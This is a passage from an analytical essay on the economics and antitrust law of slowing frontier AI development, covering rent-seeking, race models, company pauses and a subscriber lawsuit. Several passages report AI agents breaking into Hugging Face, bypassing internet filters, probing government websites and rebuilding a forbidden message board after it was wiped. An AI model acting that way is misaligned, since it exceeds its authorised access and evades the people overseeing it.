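In an auction, competing companies would bid up to $20 for each permit, since that is what a permit adds to their profit. The government would collect the whole rent of $1,200, and the companies would earn only a normal return. Customers would still pay $40 a unit, and auctioning the permits would not fix a cap that serves no purpose. The revenue would also give the government a reason to favor the cap.

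A tax of $20 a unit has the same effects in this example, because it raises the companies' cost to $40 and customers then buy 60 units. Similarly, Krueger preferred tariffs to import quotas because a tariff can reduce imports by the same amount without creating licences to compete for.

The tax and the cap stop having the same effect when demand grows, as it has for AI. Suppose customers will now pay $20 more for every unit. Under the tax, the price stays at $40 and sales rise to 80 units. Under the cap, sales stay at 60, the price rises to $60 and the rent doubles to $2,400. If each unit still does $20 of harm, the best number of sales is now 80, so part of the scarcity has become artificial even though nobody has changed the cap. But if selling more than 60 units risked a disaster, the cap would be safer than the tax.

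The government could also give the permits to existing companies in proportion to their past sales. Nobody would then need to lobby for a larger share, provided the companies had not expected the scheme. If they had, they would have raised their sales beforehand to qualify for more permits, much as Krueger's factory owners built capacity to qualify for licences.

Free permits are also hard to withdraw. Charles Rowley's introduction to Tullock's *Virginia Political Economy* (2004) describes what Tullock called the transitional gains trap. If each permit earns $20 a year indefinitely and investors want a 5 per cent return, a company that received a permit free can sell it for $400. The buyer earns only an ordinary return but would lose $400 if the government lifted the cap, so it will fight to keep the cap even though the original recipient took the gain. Investors who buy an AI company's shares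 after a limit has raised their price would be in the same position.

A government might give every permit to one company to prevent a contest. That company would use only 40 of the 60 permits, because selling fewer units at $60 each would earn it $1,600. The extra scarcity would cancel the $200 gain from the cap. An auction could end the same way if one bidder bought all the permits, so the government would have to limit how many each company could hold. Even so, Krueger concluded that a monopoly would usually leave a country with more income than an open contest, and in this example it does.

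She thought that governments had to either choose the recipients and appear to favour them, or let everyone compete and waste more resources. She also worried that people who watched such contests might come to believe that wealth was a reward for influence. They might then demand more controls over business, which would create more rents.

### Why real contests look smaller

People seem to spend much less on rent-seeking than the formula predicts. Tullock noticed this himself, at least for the United States, and Hillman and Ursprung defend his two main explanations for it.

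One explanation is that voters punish politicians for obvious favours, so politicians provide smaller ones in disguise. Tullock's example was a city that runs nearly empty buses to create jobs for drivers, because a large pay rise would be too visible. The drivers gain less than they would from the pay rise, so they have less to compete for, but the city wastes money on the buses. Public scrutiny can therefore reduce competition for favours and still leave a costly policy in place. A favour to an AI company could similarly be disguised as a technical safety requirement that only this company can easily meet.

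Tullock's other explanation is that each member of a group leaves the work to the others. This matters most when companies campaign for the cap itself. If all five will share the permits equally, each gains $240 from the cap whether or not it helps pay for the campaign. Customers who oppose the cap have the same problem. If 1,400 of them would each lose $1, then in Hillman and Ursprung's simplest model of a contest between groups, both sides together would spend less than $1, and the companies would win more than 99 per cent of the time.

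Low spending is therefore weak evidence that a restriction is harmless. The model exaggerates the customers' weakness, because it assumes that a person's hundredth hour of campaigning is no more burdensome than the first. Corchón shows that if each additional hour is harder than the last, a larger group makes more total effort than a smaller one whose members have the same individual stakes. But each customer's stake would still be tiny compared with each company's.

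Spending can also exceed the formula's prediction. In Tullock's contest, a company that spends more gets a larger share, but the others still get something. If the highest spender wins everything, rivals together spend the full value of the prize on average, even when there are only two. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, their combined spending exceeds the value of the prize in half of such contests between two rivals, and in 44 per cent when there are very many.

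The amount of rent-seeking also depends on the kind of government. Hillman and Ursprung cite work by Roger Congleton which suggests that people compete harder for favours from a single ruler than from a committee. They expect the most rent-seeking in autocracies, where individuals can openly seek favours for themselves and rulers have less need to hide the favours they grant. On this reasoning, if one political leader could approve or block AI models, companies would probably spend more on trying to influence the decisions than if a board made them.

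Finally, the formula treats all the spending as waste, which is not always right. A bribe, for instance, is a transfer, although Krueger points out that people may waste effort competing for the job of the official who receives it. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing from those, such as research competitions, that a government might want to subsidise. If an AI agency gave permits to the developers with the best safety measures, part of the $960 would pay for safety research. The agency would have to judge real safety, though, or developers would spend the money on looking safe.

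### From output to pace

Limits on the pace of AI progress make only better models scarce, because a company may still sell as much as it likes of the models it already has. Its rent comes mainly from its lead, since customers will pay extra for the best model only until another company matches it. Whether the limits create rents therefore depends on how they affect that lead.

Suppose the leading company has a capability score of 100, a follower has 90, and both would gain 10 points a year without a limit. These numbers are invented, and no real scale of capability is this simple.

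| Limit | Leader's gain per year | Follower's gain per year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On the leader alone | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal limit on both | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Limit on both, with costs that slow the follower further | 5 | 3 | 14 |

If a limit applies only to the leader, the follower catches up in two years. A company that slows down by itself takes this risk, so slowing down alone is a poor way to seek rents.

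An equal limit on the leader and the follower keeps the lead at 10 points but doubles the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present score, from one year to two. Each of the leader's models therefore stays ahead for longer. The limit also protects the leader if the follower discovers a better method that could otherwise take it from 90 to 120 in one step.

But the same rule can slow some companies more than others. A limit on research computing will hardly affect a follower that improves mainly by training on the leader's answers, or a developer in a country that does not enforce the limit. The limit could then bind the leader but not its closest competitors, and the leader's advantage would shrink.

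A limit can widen the largest companies' lead when complying with it costs every company a similar amount. If outside testing and security cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 25 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $200 million. The smaller company would have to cut its research or find new investors.

The waiting period that Amodei proposes would combine these effects. Companies behind the frontier could keep going at full speed until they reached it, so catching up would be fairly easy but pulling ahead would be harder. Competition would reduce the rent if several companies caught up, but if the costs of other requirements kept most of them out, the few at the front would share it.

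### Would a slowdown pay the leading companies?

A leading AI developer that delays its next model saves money and can keep earning from the current one, but it loses if someone else offers a similar model in the meantime. Free or cheap models matter most because they can take customers and force the leader to cut its prices.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with small budgets will catch up. In its model, one developer increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year, while another always spends $1,000. Each year, chips do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods make each calculation 2.8 times as useful. Both developers benefit from these improvements, so even the effective computing power of the developer spending $1,000 grows almost fourfold a year.

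More computing power reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but each further increase helps less. A developer with a large budget at first pulls ahead of one with a small budget, but its lead later shrinks because its extra spending buys so little. Under the main assumptions of this analysis, the gap peaks a little over three years after the small budget was enough to build a leading model. Using an older estimate of the benefits of computing power delays the peak to about ten years. If this analysis is right, pacing would not protect a leader's rent for long, because a slower leader would be even easier to catch.

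Their evidence for this is weak. They compared the best models with models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and found that the cheaper models had come much closer to the best ones on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But a leading company can sell cheap models too, so this does not show that its competitors are catching up. Scores also tend to converge when the best models approach the maximum on a test. A comparison by size instead of price was inconclusive, and the gap seemed constant or even growing.

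The theory also covers only models that learn to imitate human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated text, since these could learn skills that human text does not contain. They add that a small advantage may matter a great deal when models compete directly. Their data end in 2025, so they cannot show how close open models were to the leaders during the late-2026 dispute.

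The same growth rates suggest roughly what a leader might save by waiting. If chips and methods together improve almost fourfold in a year, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $150 million in six months. However, much of that saving comes from better methods, which the leading companies help to discover. If they all slowed their research and only chips improved, the saving would fall to about $46 million. Chips that a company has already bought or rented would also cost money while they stood idle.

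Suppose the company earns $100 million a month from its current model while it leads and $40 million a month once a cheap competitor matches it. Releasing the next model now would keep its earnings at $100 million. If waiting six months saves $150 million, the delay is profitable if the competitor needs more than three and a half months to catch up. If waiting saves only $46 million, the delay is profitable only if the competitor needs more than five months. These figures exclude any extra income from the better model, which would make waiting less attractive.

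If a limit also holds the competitor back for the full six months, the company keeps its earnings and the whole saving. A shared limit can therefore be profitable for a leader even when slowing down alone would lose it money.

The direct evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's leaders reported a competitive disadvantage, which is what one would expect if they had slowed down alone, but also what they would want the public to believe. Investors pushed up Anthropic's shares after its training delay. They may have expected lower spending and longer earnings from its existing models, expected other companies to slow down too, and/or thought the delay made a costly accident less likely.

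A leading company's support for a common limit is weak evidence of its motives, because a company protecting its profits and a company that cared only about safety would both ask for competitors to slow down too. Its views on who should receive the rent are better evidence. If it supports a limit but opposes an auction or tax that would take away the extra profit, it is harder to believe that safety is its only concern.

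## Companies that set their own pace

A frontier developer can slow down its own models without anyone's permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. But a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. Fear of a disaster is a weaker reason to take that risk than it looks, because the company could still suffer from a disaster that a rival causes.

### When slowing down alone makes sense

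*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries, and the same arithmetic applies to two companies. Each can be careful or race. Suppose the first to build a far more powerful AI system gains 100 and the second gains 20. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, it comes first three times in four. A company that races also creates a risk of disaster for both. The table gives a company's expected gain when that risk subtracts 10 from each company's gain, and when it subtracts 40.

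| Expected cost of disaster | Company's choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Be careful | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Race | 70 | 50 |
| 40 | Be careful | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | Race | 40 | 20 |

Racing against a careful rival adds 20 to a company's expected winnings, so a cost of 20 is the dividing line. At a cost of 10, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 40, it would rather be careful as long as its rival is careful too, which is a coordination game.

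If the rival races, however, the company does better to race too, even when the disaster would mean a loss of 40. Racing is better by 20 in both halves of the right-hand column. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why the size of the disaster makes no difference here. The rival has already exposed the company to it, so the loss is the same whether or not the company races. A company that is terrified of AI may therefore race as hard as one that is not worried.

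*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that AI is probably dangerous enough to make the race a coordination game, in which a company would hold back if its rival did. If a disaster would be as bad as winning is good, this is true only when the chance of disaster is above 50 per cent. If the disaster would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance at 10 per cent or more. One reader replied that a company leader who expects AI to cure ageing may value winning much more highly, which would raise the threshold.

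In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when a company in a coordination game can stop first and have its rival follow. In their model, a company compares the percentage that further work would add to its profits with the chance that the work will end the industry. If another month would add 3 per cent at a 2 per cent risk, the company continues. If the risk is 4 per cent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. It can safely stop first if the rival will notice at once, because the rival will then find that continuing alone isn't worth the risk either.

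Both companies may keep racing until disaster strikes if the news travels slowly or if each suspects that the other would never stop. Faster news is not always better, though, because each company also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops can never restart, but a real company can end its pause at any time, so its rival has less reason to follow.

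Some companies have a reason to slow down even if their rivals won't. A company with a secure lead might come first 90 per cent of the time if it races and 88 per cent if it is careful, so being careful would lower its expected winnings by only 1.6. Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing company creates all the danger. But if a second one would add to the danger, holding back could easily reduce the leader's expected losses by more than 1.6.

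Liability can also change the choice. If racing cost a company more than 20 in damages, it would be careful whatever its rival did. Tan therefore recommends liability, along with making the winner share part of its prize. Tan argues that the threat of damages would deter companies even though no court could collect after the worst disasters, because companies cannot tell in advance whether an accident will be small enough for courts to keep functioning.

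### Does the market reward restraint?

Losing customers over an unsafe product would affect a company in much the same way as paying damages. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, argues that the industry does not need to slow down together because the market already rewards restraint. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's delay of a Muse model.

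His argument works for harm to customers, since a bank will not keep paying for a model that leaks its records. But customers have less reason to punish a company for harming someone else, and they may never hear about risks the company takes internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

Competition can also push companies the other way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper assumes that being first is extremely valuable and that unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but takes time.

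When the same total resources are split among more companies, each company devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's public policy school, explains that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

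Giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI. It makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few companies and more likely when there are many. So a company that the market has made rich will not necessarily be more careful.

The study is theoretical, and its result depends on how much a company gains by being first. Zuckerberg's argument would be stronger in a market where several companies could prosper with similar models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that one company can sometimes make the whole race safer by committing to a slower pace. Its rivals then have less reason to hurry, but only if they believe it will keep its word.

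### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. That makes commercial sense, since a company with a secure lead loses little by slowing down. But the change lets the company continue when the race is close, which is when it is most tempted to neglect safety. Dropping the promise also gave rivals a reason to doubt any later one.

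Both companies nevertheless slowed down later in the year.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Main cost | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, but longer for its largest planned run | Later improvements to its models | People with access to its training records |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | Disputed | No end date | A "real competitive cost", according to OpenAI | People with access to its training records |
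| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal safety tests | Planned October release dropped | Sales of the new model | Anyone could see the missing release, but only insiders the tests |
| Anthropic adopts a waiting period, November | Concern about self-improvement | 14 days for each new model | Two weeks without the new model's help | People who can see how staff use its models |
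| Anthropic delays its next model, November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | A later model and the transfer of over 100 staff | People with access to its plans and training records |

Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Tan predicts that accidents short of a catastrophe will not deter companies, because the prize for winning stays the same. OpenAI's pause is some evidence against this, although the attack also exposed the company to costs its rivals did not share.

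Reports disagree about what caused OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed it to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The reason for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

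Anthropic said it would use the six-week delay to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values, and to protect the model's weights from theft. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

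Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. The staff transfers may therefore hurt the company more than the delay, especially if they last beyond January. The 14-day wait probably hurts it even less than the delay. Even if a new model would let researchers work twice as fast as the old one, going without it for two weeks would put them only about a week behind.

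### Who inside a company can say no

All these decisions show that a company can stop itself when its leaders want to, but not whether anyone could stop it against their wishes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three questions that every AI company should answer in public. According to the paper, each answer should include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a power to stop, which someone has used or tested. A company that has never tested this power should say so.

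Rosenbacke and colleagues first ask who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for the decision to go ahead. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, but outsiders cannot tell from that whether a safety researcher could block a training run Amodei wanted. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production and nobody may punish them for it. They also want each important decision challenged beforehand by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on it going ahead. That is hard to arrange in a company where staff own shares. They would judge the system mainly by how many decisions changed after a challenge, because a company that listens to objections early may rarely need an emergency stop.

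Their second question is who outside the company checks its decisions, and what those people can do if they disagree. At most AI companies, outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish their findings, but cannot block a decision. Embedded evaluators will see more, but access alone does not let them block a model. Outside scrutiny still matters, because companies can miss problems in their own records. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three intrusions by its own models. It later found a fourth.

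The third question is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. The Hugging Face incident suggests that 14 days may be far too short for checking. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had been using without permission, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting, so a pause that ends before engineers understand the problem may only postpone it.

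Any company could start publishing these answers now without slowing down, so it would risk little by going first. But Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that publishing a person's name achieves little if that person faces no consequences for ignoring a warning.

### Pressure from investors

Investors may be least willing to let an AI company slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet on speed and will not allow it. They cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements, many of them lasting years, worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock market report. At that rate, the company would need more than seven years of revenue to cover the full amount, so it depends on rapid growth.

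Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, adding about $190 billion to the company's value, which seems to contradict this argument. But the shares also joined a major stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy them, and there was speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations. Other technology companies' shares rose too. 정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 7.4 per cent. Another German report, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), concluded that outsiders cannot tell which cause mattered most.

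Even if investors welcomed the delay, they might not welcome one that lasted a year or let a rival take Anthropic's customers. But their power over the company is limited. Anthropic has just raised $81 billion, so it does not need more money immediately. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh a public purpose against profit.

The share price could still influence people inside the company. Restrictions on selling up to 303 million existing shares were due to end on 15 December, about two weeks after the announcement. Anyone planning to sell some of those shares had a personal interest in how the announcement affected the price.

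### Real restraint or marketing?

Some critics dismissed Amodei's September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share offering. Alberto mentions this reading but thinks Amodei is mostly honest, partly because he called for safety regulation long before he had much power to bring it about. The November delay came after the offering, so it cannot have helped sell those shares, but Anthropic still had reasons to want good publicity. According to Nolan, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared shortly before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day trading began.

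One way to test the charge is to ask whether a company that cared nothing about safety would have done the same. If the good publicity from a delay were worth $200 million, such a company would announce one that cost it $50 million, but it would need some other reason to accept one that cost $500 million. A delay that costs a company little is therefore not much better evidence of sincerity than what economists call "cheap talk", statements that cost nothing to make.

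How much Anthropic gave up by delaying depends on whether it would otherwise have been ready to start training in November. Dated plans and chip bookings from before the announcement could show this. If the run was already late, the company gave up very little. The answer also depends on what Anthropic did with the chips in the meantime, since it could have used them to serve customers or run other capability experiments. An embedded evaluator could check both the company's readiness and its use of the chips.

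January will be another test, but only if Anthropic says beforehand what security and alignment results it needs. Otherwise it can begin training and declare itself satisfied. Amodei also makes a larger promise in his essay, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise has the same problem, because without stated criteria outsiders would not know when the company should have stopped.

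Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz considers that record mixed. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has had little choice. Dropping its promise in February counts against Anthropic, because the company gave itself more freedom to continue just when stopping would be expensive.

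OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to confirm than a training delay, since anyone could see that the release did not happen. The decision cost the company sales. But a model that went beyond its authorised limits might have cost OpenAI more in lawsuits and lost customers, so a company concerned only with profit could have made the same decision.

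## Agreements between companies and antitrust law

Companies unwilling to slow down alone could agree to slow down together. But such an agreement would look a lot like a cartel, in which rivals agree to restrict something their customers value. Suppose one company plans to release a better model in March and its rival plans to follow in April. If they agree to wait until September, their customers go without both models for months, and neither company has to cut prices or spend more on research to keep up with the other. They may have agreed because they feared a disaster or because a shared limit protects the leaders' rent, and no one could tell which from the agreement alone.

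### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They usually follow the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But a few kinds of agreement are so often harmful that courts condemn them without considering their benefits. These agreements are called illegal per se, and they include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

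*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that companies joining a pause would be promising their rivals to hold back products. If a court saw this as a plain limit on output, the companies would lose before they could explain the danger that led them to pause.

A restriction is more likely to survive an antitrust challenge if it is a minor part of a useful joint project. When a baker sells her shop, for example, she may promise not to open another one across the street. The promise limits competition, but nobody would pay much for the shop without it. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, courts apply the rule of reason to a promise like this if the larger deal reasonably needs it. AI companies might similarly build a shared test for dangerous biological knowledge and agree to hold back each model for the ten days the test takes. The French technology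 site Clubic explains that this defence becomes much weaker if the pause is the agreement's main purpose.

Holland & Knight, a law firm, adds that the way companies describe their agreement matters. A promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule.

### The engineers' defence

The Supreme Court has already rejected safety as a defence for an agreement to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete for jobs on price, so they could discuss fees only after a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault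 on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

Even under the rule of reason, a judge might refuse to count the lives that an agreement between AI companies would save. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of unnamed antitrust experts, one of whom thought that the engineers' case arguably stops courts from weighing other benefits, such as safety, against a loss of competition.

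Felstead sees some room for argument because an AI disaster would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the companies. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the court still struck down the society's rule. The companies could more plausibly argue that their agreement was narrower. The engineers' ban covered simple and complicated projects alike, while a pause might apply only to models that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

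### Acting alike without agreeing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. If one petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows, neither has broken the law, even though drivers pay the same as if the owners had planned it together. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had all stayed out of each other's territory. The Supreme Court threw out the case because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding, and the customers had not offered facts that suggested an agreement. AI companies may also slow down at the same time, provided each decides for itself.

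Companies can form an agreement without signing anything or meeting. In the 1930s, the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them and asked them to make cheaper cinemas raise their ticket prices. The distributors went along. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan depended on all of them.

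### Asking the government for a limit

Companies may jointly ask the government for a restriction they could not lawfully agree on among themselves. Lawyers call this the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, from 1961, railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking business. In the second, from 1965, large coal companies and a miners' union were accused of pressing the government to set a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover such lobbying, even when the lobbyists want to ruin their competitors.

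Four AI companies could therefore lobby Congress together for a 90-day waiting period, even if they only wanted the economic rent. The statement that employees of the frontier developers published in July is probably safe too, because it asked the US government to act.

The protection does not cover everything companies might do to get a law passed. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this boycott was illegal per se, although its target was the government. AI companies would face the same problem if they agreed to stop training until Congress passed a law.

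Lobbying a private standards body also carries more antitrust risk than lobbying Congress. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield this from antitrust law as a request to government, even though many states and cities adopted the association's code as law. Companies could try the same tactic on the industry standards body that Hassabis proposes.

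### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California.

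They say the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, which makes a subscription worth less. They say most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded to Amodei's essay. They also cite the employees' statement from July as an early sign of coordination.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their case therefore depends on showing that the companies agreed with one another, which is the weakest part of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces the post in which Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators. Musk's reply was three words long. None of the replies quoted in these reports set a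 date, a speed or a limit on any model, and admitting evaluators does not restrict what OpenAI can sell. Amodei had also written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, which suggests that he thought the important talks had not begun.

The plaintiffs' best precedent may be the case about the letter to the film distributors. Amodei's essay was likewise an open invitation, his rivals answered within hours, and Altman soon wrote that they need not wait for an exemption. But the distributors did what the letter asked, while Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to slow down.

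Judges also look for behaviour that would make little sense for a company acting alone. OpenAI's leaders said their September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The statement helps persuade the public that OpenAI was sincere, but the plaintiffs could use it to argue that the company expected its rivals to slow down too. OpenAI can answer that its agents had misbehaved, which gave it a reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

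The subscribers would also have difficulty proving harm, because they would have to show which better models they would otherwise have had, and when. When they sued, six days of slower progress could not yet have made much difference to anyone's subscription. If the case gets far enough for the subscribers to demand internal documents, private messages between the companies would matter far more than the public posts.

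### Does pacing need an exemption?

Amodei wants the government to mediate between the companies or at least to let them talk. The argument for an antitrust exemption has five premises:

1. Slowing the frontier would prevent serious harm.
2. Companies will not slow down enough unless their rivals do too.
3. Antitrust law forbids the agreement they need or makes it too risky to attempt.
4. Congress can permit that agreement without also permitting an ordinary cartel.
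5. Nothing else would work as well in the time available.

People who think the danger is exaggerated reject the whole argument. Zuckerberg denies that companies need each other's help to slow down, because he thinks customers already reward caution. But Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and formerly the second most senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the companies want an antitrust exemption because they do not want to slow down alone while their rivals continue at full speed, according to Clubic.

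Lawyers disagree about whether current law prohibits agreements to slow AI development. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the same division, says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. A slowdown could increase output by preventing a larger loss. Suppose a three-month delay costs customers $5 billion but removes a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would close the industry for years and cost them $100 billion. The delay prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, so customers have an expected net gain of $5 billion. Because this argument is about output rather than safety in general, the engineers' case does not clearly rule it out. But the result depends on the 10 per cent estimate, and a court would have to get much of its evidence for that figure from the companies.

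John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, is less optimistic. He thinks the companies have made their position hard to defend by presenting the slowdown as their goal, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at why. The companies could have described the plan as writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence. But new wording would not be enough if the protocols did little and the real agreement was to slow down.

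Even a company that expected to win in court might not want to take the risk. A successful antitrust plaintiff collects three times the loss. If a pause cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. Felstead adds that states can sue regardless of what the federal government decides. A federal investigation alone could last for years and cover millions of pages of documents, according to Clubic, even if it found nothing wrong.

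This fear may deter useful cooperation as well as harmful agreements. An article in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that the possibility of enforcement alone can deter cautious companies. Felstead (2025) raises this concern about joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already share safety testing protocols and take part in joint evaluations, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter post from mid-2026. The evidence that companies need protection from antitrust law is therefore stronger for an agreement on speed than for joint safety testing.

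An agreement on speed is also the easiest to abuse. David Sacks calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and considers their request a pretext for building a cartel. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" and want to structure safety talks without waiting for better leadership in Washington. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

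Sacks and the other critics could be right to oppose an antitrust exemption even if they are wrong about why the companies want it. Executives who ask for it because they fear a disaster, or their successors, may later use it to protect profits. Congress could limit the exemption to conversations about accidents and tests, which would leave little to abuse, but those are the conversations for which companies least need an exemption. If it also covered how fast each company may improve its models, it would allow the kind of agreement that could create a shortage and raise prices for customers. An official supervising the talks would still have to judge whether the shortage was justified.

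An exemption looks politically difficult. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried earlier in the year to add a narrow one to the annual defence policy bill. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the Senate, so a bill that needed 60 votes would require support from at least four Republicans.

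### A law or guidance instead

Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself. Felstead notes that companies obeying a binding law are not conspiring. He considers this the cleanest solution, though in June he thought it was the least likely to happen soon.

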